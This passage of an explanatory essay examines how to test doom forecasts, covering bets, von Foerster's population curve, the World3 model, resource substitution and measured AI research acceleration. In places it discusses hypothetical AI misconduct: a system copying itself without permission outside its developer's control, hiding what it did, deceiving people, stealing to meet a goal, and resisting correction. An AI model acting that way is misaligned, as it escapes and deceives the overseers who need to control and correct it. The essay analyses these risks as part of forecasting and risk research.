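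A bet that tests the danger more directly would have to be about control. It could be on whether, before the end of 2029, an AI system will copy itself without permission onto computers outside its developer's control and keep running there for a week. Suppose a worried researcher gives this a 30 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. If the researcher pays the sceptic $15 for a promise of $100 if it happens, the researcher expects to gain $15 and the sceptic $10. The sceptic might reply that such an escape would prove only that the company had poor security. Before betting, they should therefore each write down how much the result would change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and choose a different event if the sceptic's answer is "not at all".

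The bettors should also agree on what happens if nobody builds a sufficiently capable system by 2029. The sceptic could then win without having been right about the danger, just as the lack of a wheat shortage in 1931 could not test Crookes's forecast. The simplest remedy is to call off the bet and return the money unless AI systems have passed a named test of ability by then. Because luck can decide one event, as it did in Simon's bet, they would learn more from betting on ten different events, provided that a single accident could not decide them all.

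Someone has to judge the result of a bet, and may have to interpret its terms. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, got the writer Kirkpatrick Sale to bet $1,000 that society would collapse by 2020. Sale hurriedly named three signs of collapse: a worthless dollar and a depression, a revolt of the poor against the rich, and a significant number of environmental catastrophes. Kelly said the world would not be "even close" to this. Karpf, who has studied the magazine's history, argues that the bet could have meant either that all three disasters would fully occur or that the world would move toward them. The judge, an editor who had worked with both men, chose the stricter meaning. He gave Sale the point on the environment but awarded the bet to Kelly, and Sale took a year to accept that he had lost.

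The judge of an AI bet would need access to evidence as well as clear wording. The company that ran the system might be the only party with records of an escape, and it would have reasons to keep them private. The system might also have hidden what it did. Caplan and Yudkowsky's contract allows for deception by counting the world as surviving if people still seem to be walking about on it, even if an AI is deceiving them. That rule works for extinction, which would be hard to overlook. For a bet on whether an AI has escaped control, the two sides would have to name an outside investigator beforehand and get the company to agree to open its records. Without that agreement, a lack of reported escapes in 2029 should not count for much in the sceptic's favour.

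## Checking growth curves and computer models that end in disaster

The most exact forecast date in the resource debate was 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity at about that time. They chose the exact day because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). A month before that date, the world had about 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

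A runaway growth curve depends on feedback, in which growth causes more growth. To check the curve, a reader can find the feedback, ask what could break it, and work out which data would first show that it had broken. The same check applies to computer models that end in collapse and to forecasts of runaway AI progress.

### A population curve that reaches infinity

Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that human populations grow faster than exponentially. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at producing food and overcoming natural hazards, and its percentage growth rate should rise with its size. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

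dN/dt = aN², which gives N = K ÷ (T − t)

Here t is the year, a and K are constants (K = 1/a), and T is the year in which the formula reaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth. Using 24 population estimates from the time of Christ onwards, they obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that we can treat it as 1. The population then doubles each time the number of years left halves, so the doubling time is always half the time left. In 1960 there were 67 years left and the doubling time was about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that it should have been about five years by 2016 and about six months by the end of 2025.

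The curve typically missed the population estimates by only 7 per cent, and the date at which it reached infinity had a margin of 5.5 years either way. But that margin measures only how tightly one kind of curve fits one set of data. *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) fitted a similar curve, with an exponent of 0.70, to estimates for the years 400 to 1900, and that curve reached infinity in 1980. Leaving out the early centuries and the twentieth century had made the date 47 years earlier.

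Biology also limits how fast a population can grow. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America with some of the highest birth rates ever recorded, grew by about 4 per cent a year. The growth rate on the 1960 curve is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it passes 4 per cent in 2002. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that the curve would fail by about then, even if families everywhere became as large as the Hutterites'.

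### How long the curve held

Accounts of when the curve failed differ by more than a decade. TechSpot puts the end of its close fit in the late 1970s and Shendruk in the 1990s, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. Taagepera's population figures allow a direct comparison:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve's error | Yearly growth over the next decade: curve | Yearly growth over the next decade: actual |
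|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | −8% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.67 | −11% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | −11% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | −5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.02 | +14% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.86 | +59% | | |

Someone who checked only the total in 1990 would have found the best match in thirty years, but only because the curve had been too low and was catching up with the real population before overshooting it. The problem was already visible in the growth rate, which fell in the 1980s when the curve predicted it would rise. In 1987 *Science* published a letter by the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total was still ahead of the curve, but the growth rate was by then well below the predicted rate.

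The curve was more accurate than some ordinary forecasts and less accurate than others. In 1951 the United Nations expected at most about 3.6 billion people in 1980, and the curve came much closer to the actual count. But the UN's 1958 projection for 2000, about 6.3 billion, was closer than the curve's 6.9 billion. Ordinary forecasts were also a fairly low standard. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, compared a thousand population forecasts with later counts and found "ample room for improvement".

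### What broke the feedback

The feedback required more people to produce more technology, technology to support more people, and parents to keep having enough children to use the extra capacity. The last condition stopped holding. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that women had about five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now. Parents could have fed larger families than their grandparents did, but chose smaller ones. The population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion, and another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022, whereas on a hyperbolic curve the second doubling takes half as long as the first.

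*Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, by the economist Javier Birchenall (*Science*, October 2026), looks back at the forecast. A TechSpot article that links to it traces the weakening of the feedback to the mid-1960s. A 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer had found that larger populations grew faster over roughly a million years of history. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens that relationship. The new figures cover only a tiny part of the period, but they carry a lot of weight because they include the largest populations.

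The oldest figures have a different weakness. Researchers estimate early populations partly from assumptions about technology and how densely people could live on the land. If those assumptions already link population to technology, a good fit to the estimates partly reflects the assumptions.

Some readers think Birchenall took a joke too seriously. Luis Rocha, who discussed von Foerster's paper with him, calls it "tongue-in-cheek" in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show that past trends are a hopeless guide to a system that can adapt, and to urge people to limit population before the planet's limits did. The paper supports much of this. Its subtitle says population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and TIME magazine reported the forecast's conditions at the time. The paper's closing pages call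 for a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, by keeping families to just over two children.

The curve is best read as an upper bound, or as a conditional forecast whose condition failed, but these readings make it almost impossible to refute, because population must reach infinity if it keeps following the formula. The paper also made a testable claim, that controlling population would be "extraordinarily difficult". Average family size has since fallen almost to the level it advocated. Some governments used coercion, but births also fell steeply in countries that used none.

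### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* used a more elaborate model, World3, which tracks several stocks, or quantities that build up or run down over time. The main ones are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. At each time step from 1900 to 2100, the program uses the current stocks to calculate births, deaths, investment, harvests and so on, then updates the stocks.

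Population and industry both grow through feedback, because people have children who have children and factories make the machines for more factories. Other feedbacks slow this growth. Pollution and crowding reduce harvests and shorten lives, and scarce resources make industry less productive. These feedbacks often act late. Pollution takes years to do its damage, and parents take time to start having fewer children after child mortality falls. Population and industry can therefore grow beyond what the planet can support before anything stops them.

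Depletion of non-renewable resources causes the collapse in the "standard run", which assumes no major change in how the world works. The model starts with enough of these resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Obtaining them takes 5 per cent of industrial capital while at least 60 per cent of them remain, 10 per cent when half remain and 50 per cent when three-tenths remain. Industry then has too little capital left to replace worn-out machines, so output falls. Farms lose their supplies of fertiliser and fuel, food runs short and the death rate rises. Industrial output per person peaks around 2015 and population around 2030.

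Meadows and her colleagues warned that the exact dates in their model meant little, but they thought it significant that growth ended well before 2100. When they doubled the model's resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead.

### The reserve table

Critics often quote a different part of the book as a failed forecast. A table listed how long known reserves of each material would last. For copper it gave 36 years at the current rate of use, 21 years if use kept growing at 4.6 per cent a year, and 48 years if use grew at that rate but reserves were five times as large. The formula behind the second figure is

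years left = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

where s is the number of years at constant use and r is the growth rate. For copper, ln(1 + 0.046 × 36) ÷ 0.046 is about 21. Multiplying the reserves by five little more than doubles the time, because growing use consumes the extra copper quickly.

The middle column shows only when each resource would run out if nobody found any more and use kept growing. But in *Forbes* in 1989, the journalist Ronald Bailey presented it as predictions that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. The table's last column allowed for larger reserves, and World3 did not use the individual figures. It treated all non-renewable resources as a single stock. Still, many readers came away with the short dates, and a table of known reserves was a poor way to convey how much people could eventually extract.

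*The Limits to Growth* treated income the same way, extending existing growth rates to 2000 for ten large countries. It stressed that the results were not predictions, as Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* acknowledges. In 2010 dollars, the method gave an income per person of $120,000 for Japan and $56,000 for the United States. Japan actually reached about $46,000 and the United States $44,000. The book had challenged anyone who disagreed to say which factor would change, when and why. That is a reasonable request, but a critic can have good grounds for expecting Japan's 1960s growth to slow without knowing the year.

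### Objections to the model

McGinnis (1973), in *Silly, yet important book*, thought the book's claims and likely influence made it important, but found its method silly. That year, the economist William Nordhaus made a detailed case against World2, a forerunner of World3 built by the engineer Jay Forrester, in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He complained that Forrester had drawn none of the model's relationships from data and had left out technical progress, new discoveries and substitution. He also objected that births in the model rose with living standards, although richer countries had fewer births. Changing such assumptions could remove the collapse from the model's results.

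Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had taken one relationship from the model in isolation and compared it with data in which everything else varied too. They said that birth rates in the whole model did fall as countries industrialised. Their reply is fair on that point, since food, crowding and pollution also affect births in World2. It is weaker on the complaint about technology. World3 modelled births in more detail, with higher incomes leading people to want smaller families, but technology in its standard run was still far less powerful than Nordhaus thought realistic.

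In *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Sam Cole and others, a University of Sussex group found that adding continuous technical progress to the parts of World3 that lacked it could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely. Meadows and her colleagues answered that the group had assumed technology would improve forever, in every area at once, without the costs and delays of real technology. One of their own earlier runs had assumed plentiful nuclear energy, heavy recycling, a quarter of the pollution per unit of output, doubled crop yields and perfect birth control, and growth still ended before 2100.

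The improvements in that run happened only once, so the two sides were testing different things. Suppose industry grows by 4 per cent a year. If engineers halve the resources needed for each product, total use returns to its old level in less than 18 years. If they reduce the resources needed by about 4 per cent every year, total use never rises. The two sides mainly disagreed about how long improvement could continue and what it would cost, and neither could settle that by running the model. In later editions of the book, Meadows and her colleagues included a scenario in which technology keeps improving, with costs and delays. The economy in that scenario eventually declines, but population does not crash.

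Nordhaus followed his earlier criticism with an estimate in 1992 that limits on resources and the environment would slow economic growth by about a third of a percentage point a year, less than technology was likely to add. His estimate leaves out the kind of sudden, irreversible damage that most worries resource pessimists, but it gave people in the debate a number they could check.

### Fifty years of data

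Several researchers have since compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run better than the book's scenarios with advanced technology or deliberate stabilisation. In 2014 he suggested that the first stages of collapse might be close or already under way.

Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared data up to about 2019 with four scenarios from a later edition. The closest matches were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the run with continually improving technology, which ends in a gentler decline. In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's settings to fit data up to 2022. The adjusted model's curves peaked a few years later and at higher levels, but the run still ended in collapse.

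These results are evidence against the claim that events have already refuted *The Limits to Growth*. They are much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming, because the standard run mostly shows growth until its peak. Someone who expected population and industry to keep growing would have predicted much the same data.

Taagepera's paper shows that a good match to past data can be weak evidence for a forecast. Besides the curve that reaches infinity in 1980, he fitted one that levels off at 10.2 billion people. The two differ by less than 1 per cent in 1900 and by about 2 per cent in 1920. Even perfect population counts would not have let someone in 1900 choose between the two curves. By 1960 they were 32 per cent apart, which made the choice easy.

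Nebel's adjustment has the same limitation. Tuning a model's numbers without changing its relationships will make it fit the past better, but it will still end in the same way. To test the collapse, researchers need to examine the relationship that causes it, which in the standard run is the rising share of capital that goes into obtaining resources. If that share stayed low after industry had used well over half of what could be extracted, that would be strong evidence against this version of the collapse. The roughly level metal prices of the past century suggest that extraction has not yet become much harder overall. But the model also keeps that share low for decades, so level prices are only mild evidence against it. The estimate of how much can be extracted matters more, and later discoveries have tended to raise it.

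### Restoring the feedback with machines

Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that AI could restore the feedback between economic growth and invention that ended when population growth slowed. Economic growth used to produce more people, some of whom became inventors. Once families shrank, richer societies bought more machines instead, but those machines couldn't invent anything. AI that does research would let people turn money into researchers again. They could spend the proceeds of each discovery on computers to run more AI researchers and make the next discovery sooner. On this argument, growth could become hyperbolic again even if AI weren't much more intelligent than people, though Alexander expected something else to limit it eventually.

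His argument shows how the loop could close, but growth will accelerate only if discoveries don't become harder too quickly. Suppose AI does research twice as fast each time its ability doubles. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will speed up. If it needs three times as much, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing the research.

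*AI 2027*, which Alexander later co-wrote, puts this loop inside an imaginary company called OpenBrain. AI makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster in early 2026, three times as fast in early 2027 and about fifty times as fast by September 2027. The team behind it graded the 2025 portion in early 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative descriptions were on schedule.

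Recht would give the scenario little credit for such matches, since he calls works like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He thinks exponential progress follows from exponential spending, so a continuing curve may only show that investors are still paying.

If he is right, the feedback depends on investors and can stop if they stop investing. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) considers what happens as computing becomes cheaper. If its price halves, customers must buy twice as much to keep total spending the same, and spending falls if they buy less than that. For decades, growth in purchases has nearly offset falling prices, and information technology has kept a broadly constant share of the economy. If that continues, he expects most of the money invested in the largest data centres to be lost and the building boom to stop. He finds this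 slightly more plausible at present than AI taking over the economy, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

Revenue figures seem to suggest the opposite. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in the part of 2026 he covers. A hyperbolic curve would produce a rising growth rate like this. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic was making up more of the total. The combined growth rate could therefore rise even if neither company's growth sped up.

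Combining fast and slow growers in one total can by itself make growth appear to accelerate. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The same check applies to any total of this kind, including world population.

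### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

Revenue is only distantly related to AI research, so a better test of Alexander's loop is whether AI speeds up that research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this. Its staff examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, but the headline description in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that limit.

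The main estimate in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

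Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If so, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. This is evidence against the simplest version of Recht's objection, in which progress only follows spending. But companies also spend on staff and on computing power for experiments, so money could still have played a larger role.

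Outsiders can't fully check the assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than critics of World3 had to rely on its modellers, because those critics could run the model themselves.

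Even so, the result is faster than *AI 2027* on one reading. The scenario's speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which it treats as about half of AI progress; the rest comes from more computing power. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone doubles the overall pace. OpenBrain reaches that point in early 2027, and Anthropic may have reached it by October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) therefore puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

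A single doubling can't support that extrapolation, because several kinds of growth would produce it. Suppose progress ran at its old speed in October 2025 and at twice that speed a year later:

| Possible pattern | Speed in October 2026 | Speed in April 2027 | Speed in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off improvement | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Exponential rise in speed | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
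| Hyperbolic rise in speed | 2 times | 4 times | Infinite |

The last entry can't happen, as with population in 2026, so it is more useful to ask how long progress would stay near that path. METR's figure is an average since October 2025, so it doesn't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end of that period. Present estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so even the April figures might be hard to tell apart. A second assessment using the same tests and methods would be much more informative than another argument about the first.

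### What would show a break

Population growth showed its first departure from the curve in its growth rate, and AI progress would probably do the same. Models could keep setting records for some time after the feedback weakened. The sign of weakening would be that each new generation of AI researchers shortened the time to the next by less than the previous generation had, or not at all, while spending kept rising.

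One likely cause is work that AI can't speed up. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that instant, they finish at most twice as much research, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI can do 90 per cent of the work instantly, the limit is ten times. Thomas Kwa of METR has used a similar argument about coding at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. This is a reason to watch what still takes up researchers' time, such as choosing ideas and waiting for experiments, as well as how much code AI writes. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The bottleneck in population growth was not obvious in 1960 either, although anyone tracking births per woman would soon have seen it.

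A curve can also appear to flatten because the tests have become too easy. Once models answer nearly every question in a test, their scores can hardly rise even if the models keep improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Population researchers did not have this problem, since a census works as well for eight billion people as for three billion. Anyone who claims that AI progress has slowed should therefore show it on tests that the best models still often fail.

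None of these measurements tests whether the disaster would happen. World3 calculates the disaster, because hunger and pollution raise the death rate in the model. In *AI 2027*, faster research leads to catastrophe only if the resulting systems have harmful aims and people fail to notice or correct them in time. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and humanity dies out, and another in which it slows down, makes its systems safer and people survive. Both follow the same path until the autumn of 2027, so even if real events matched the scenario perfectly up to then, that would not favour either ending.

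METR answered the two questions separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

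## Asking whether substitution and innovation could prevent the harm

A forecast can correctly predict growth but wrongly predict disaster, because people may respond to trouble before it arrives. Much of the argument over World3 concerned how strong that response would be. Simon explained in separate steps how shortages produce this response, so we can check which steps were present in old resource cases and which are present for AI.

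### How a shortage can pay for its own cure

When a strike closes several large copper mines, buyers compete for the remaining copper and its price rises. Builders and manufacturers who can manage with less buy less. Scrap dealers strip old cable that wasn't worth stripping at the old price. Mining companies reopen poor deposits and look for new ones, while engineers try aluminium, plastic or a design that needs no metal. Using less and recycling can help within months. A new mine or material may take ten years or more, but it keeps supplying the market after the shortage ends, which is how Simon thought a shortage could leave people better off.

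Substitution and innovation don't require anyone to know how much copper the earth holds, or to care about anyone else's supply. Simon therefore objected to what he called engineering forecasts, which subtract expected use from the known stock. He asked instead whether there was a convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past, and whether anyone could explain the past trend. If he found no such reason and had a good explanation, he extended the trend. The method depends heavily on the first question, and people who fear AI think they have a convincing reason to expect the future to differ.

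### Inputs that are easy or hard to replace

Some inputs are easier to replace than others. Economists measure this with the **elasticity of substitution**, the percentage by which users cut their use of one input relative to another when its relative price rises by 1 per cent. If the price of copper rises by 1 per cent relative to aluminium, and manufacturers respond by using 2 per cent less copper per tonne of aluminium, the elasticity is 2.

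Take a factory that makes 100 units of output from 100 units of input A and 100 of input B. If the elasticity σ is the same at every price, a standard formula for its output is

output = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens when the supply of A falls by nine-tenths:

| | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with 100 of A and 100 of B | 100 | 100 |
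| Output with 10 of A and 100 of B | 43 | 18 |
| Amount of B that would restore output to 100 | 284 | No amount |

With the higher elasticity, the factory can return to full output by nearly tripling its use of B, but with the lower one, its output can never exceed 20, no matter how much B it buys. A scarce input limits output in this way whenever the elasticity is below 1.

Ecological economists, who study the economy as one part of the natural world, reply to Simon that many natural systems belong in the right-hand column. Herman Daly, a founder of the field, gave the example of fishing. More boats can't make up for missing fish, because boats are useful only for catching them.

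An expensive experiment in Arizona supports the ecological economists. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a giant glasshouse designed to supply all their air, water and food. Within sixteen months the oxygen had fallen from 21 per cent to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. The pollinating insects died out. This one failure suggests that we are a long way from building a replacement for a working ecosystem, though it doesn't prove that nobody ever will.

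Simon's defenders can answer that an elasticity describes current technology, which inventors can change. Farmers had no large-scale replacement for Chilean nitrate until chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. The answer is sound as long as someone is looking for a replacement and the old supply lasts until they find it.

### Three shortages that invention eased

The Green Revolution did more than anything else to prevent the famines Ehrlich forecast, but it fits Simon's mechanism rather badly. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, and the Mexican government set up a programme to improve Mexico's crops. Norman Borlaug joined it the next year and bred wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. Heavily fertilised wheat grew so tall that it fell over, so in the 1950s he began crossing it with short plants descended from a Japanese variety. Mexican farmers received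 the first short varieties in 1962. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations and the Philippine government set up the International Rice Research Institute, which released a short rice called IR8 in 1966.

India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from 12.3 million tonnes in 1965 to 20.1 million in 1970. The average yield rose from about 0.9 tonnes a hectare to 1.3 over the same period, and is now about 3.5. William Gaud, an American aid official, named the Green Revolution in March 1968, two months before *The Population Bomb* came out.

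Prices did affect farming in India, where the government guaranteed farmers a minimum price for wheat and subsidised their fertiliser. But charities and governments paid for the breeding. A seed company would have struggled to recover that cost, because farmers could save their own seed. The breeding also took about twenty years, so if it had begun only when Ehrlich published his warning, the new wheat would have arrived after the decade he was writing about. The Green Revolution is good evidence that invention can come soon enough to prevent a shortage, but weak evidence that a market will prompt the work in time.

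Optical fibre is a common example of substitution because glass replaced copper in long-distance telephone cables. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at a British telecommunications laboratory, calculated that light could carry calls through glass that was pure enough. The American company Corning made such glass in 1970. The first fibre cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, roughly ten times as many as the last copper one.

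Copper's price did little to start the work on optical fiber, because telephone companies wanted capacity much more than they wanted to save copper. The substitute was partly a lucky by-product, and it replaced copper only for carrying signals. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so motors and house wiring still need metal, and the world went on using more copper every decade.

Shale oil comes closest to Simon's account. Shale is too dense for oil to flow through it to a well, so drillers bore sideways along the layer and pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock. George Mitchell's Texas company spent most of the 1980s and 1990s learning to extract gas this way. Oil then rose above $140 a barrel in 2008 and stayed near $100 from 2011 to 2014, which made it profitable to use the same methods for oil. American oil output more than doubled in ten years, reversing the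 decline that Hubbert had forecast. Even here, federal research and a tax credit had supported Mitchell's work for years before the price rose.

### Where the price gives no warning, or the wrong one

In an open-access fishery, which anyone may enter, a rising price makes the shortage worse. A cod worth $10 today might be worth $20 if it grew for another two years. But a skipper who leaves it in the sea among a hundred competing boats has about one chance in a hundred of catching it later, so leaving it is worth about 20 cents to him. When fish become scarce and expensive, every skipper has more reason to catch the rest.

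Innovation sped up the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply. In 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, putting some 30,000 people out of work, and it reopened a small commercial fishery only in 2024. Trawlers with sonar could find the last dense shoals, and because their catch per hour stayed high, government scientists overestimated how many cod were left.

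The passenger pigeon shows that a good substitute can hide a loss. Billions lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, and hunters sold them as cheap meat. As the pigeons disappeared, shoppers bought chicken and beef instead, so the price of meat did not reflect the species' coming extinction. The last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914.

Greenhouse gases have no price unless a government imposes one. A driver pays for petrol but not for the warming it causes, and shale oil ended a shortage of petrol by giving people more carbon to burn. Governments can supply the missing incentive to find substitutes. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high payments for solar electricity, which created a market for panels while they were still expensive. Manufacturers then cut their price by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. Innovation did provide a substitute for fossil fuels, but only after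 governments had paid for it, and the carbon already emitted remains in the air.

### Four conditions for adaptation

These cases suggest four conditions for substitution and innovation to prevent harm. People need an early signal of the trouble, and somebody has to gain by responding to it. The response must be ready before the harm becomes severe. People must also be able to recover from errors, because first attempts at a remedy often fail.

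| Case | Early signal | Someone paid to respond | Enough time | Recoverable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat and rice | Hunger and rising imports | Plant breeders, by charities and governments | Yes, because work began in 1943 | Yes, though failed harvests could kill |
| Copper telephone cables | Demand for more calls | Telephone and glass companies | Yes | Yes |
| Shale oil | High oil price | Drillers | Yes, with imports meanwhile | Yes |
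| Newfoundland cod | Present but misread | No; skippers gained by catching more | No | Only over decades |
| Passenger pigeon | None in the price of meat | No; hunters gained by killing more | No | No |
| Greenhouse gases | Good measurements since 1958 | Only where governments pay | Disputed | Only over centuries |

A rising price can meet the first two conditions at once, so Simon's mechanism works well for metals. Other arrangements can also meet both conditions, as the wheat breeders' salaries did, but somebody has to set those arrangements up.

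The fourth condition changes how well people must do on the others. If engineers build ten versions of a machine and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working as intended, they should expect about one failure. If they can repair it, they learn something and carry on. But if any failure is final, their chance of getting through all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

### The case that society will adapt to AI

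The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe what they consider the median outcome, but do not give probabilities for their forecasts.

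Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of time to adapt to AI, because after a method is invented, people still have to build products with it and change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop, because each round of testing could expand only as far as safety allowed.

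They think slow adoption also gives early warning of problems. A company would not let an AI system make important decisions until it had done well on less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also think companies can have a financial reason to respond, since Waymo, which was cautious with its driverless cars, did better commercially than Cruise and Uber, which were not. Where markets fail to reward safety, they expect regulators to step in, as they eventually did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation.

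Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, to deal with errors. They want defences spread across society, such as email filters against AI-written fraud and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, so that no single failure is decisive. They also expect AI to help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit some exceptions. They leave out military AI. They accept that a company might be so large that its failure would bring down civilisation, and that neither markets nor regulators have dealt well with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. Their sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), adds misuse as a more damaging exception, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations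 to adopt AI. Protection against misuse therefore depends on preparing in advance, and they write that governments have done too little of this. They still prefer resilience to restricting powerful models, because they think restrictions would gain a few months at most.

Pooley, Tupy and other writers at Human Progress defend the general theory behind this optimism, that people invent their way out of shortages. Some readers of Human Progress's newsletter have applied it to AI. One wrote in the comments that humanity has survived by "discovering more knowledge faster than new threats emerge". That is a fair description of the record so far, but a single failure could be final, however many threats people have already overcome. Another reader argued that AI would never destroy humanity because it needs people to supply electricity and maintain its hardware, but that protection would end once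 machines could do the work themselves.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will be adopted slowly and that people can control it without making its aims match theirs. It also rejects their treatment of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with harmful aims causes a disaster, as a "speculative risk", meaning one that may turn out to be zero once we know more. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty, but astronomers could make them from a safe distance, years ahead. The AI Futures Project's main disagreement is over whether AI researchers can do the equivalent.

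### The case that the first failure is final

Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the fourth condition. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the history of AI into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so researchers can survive their mistakes. In the second, a system could kill everyone if it preferred to. Researchers must develop their safety methods in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

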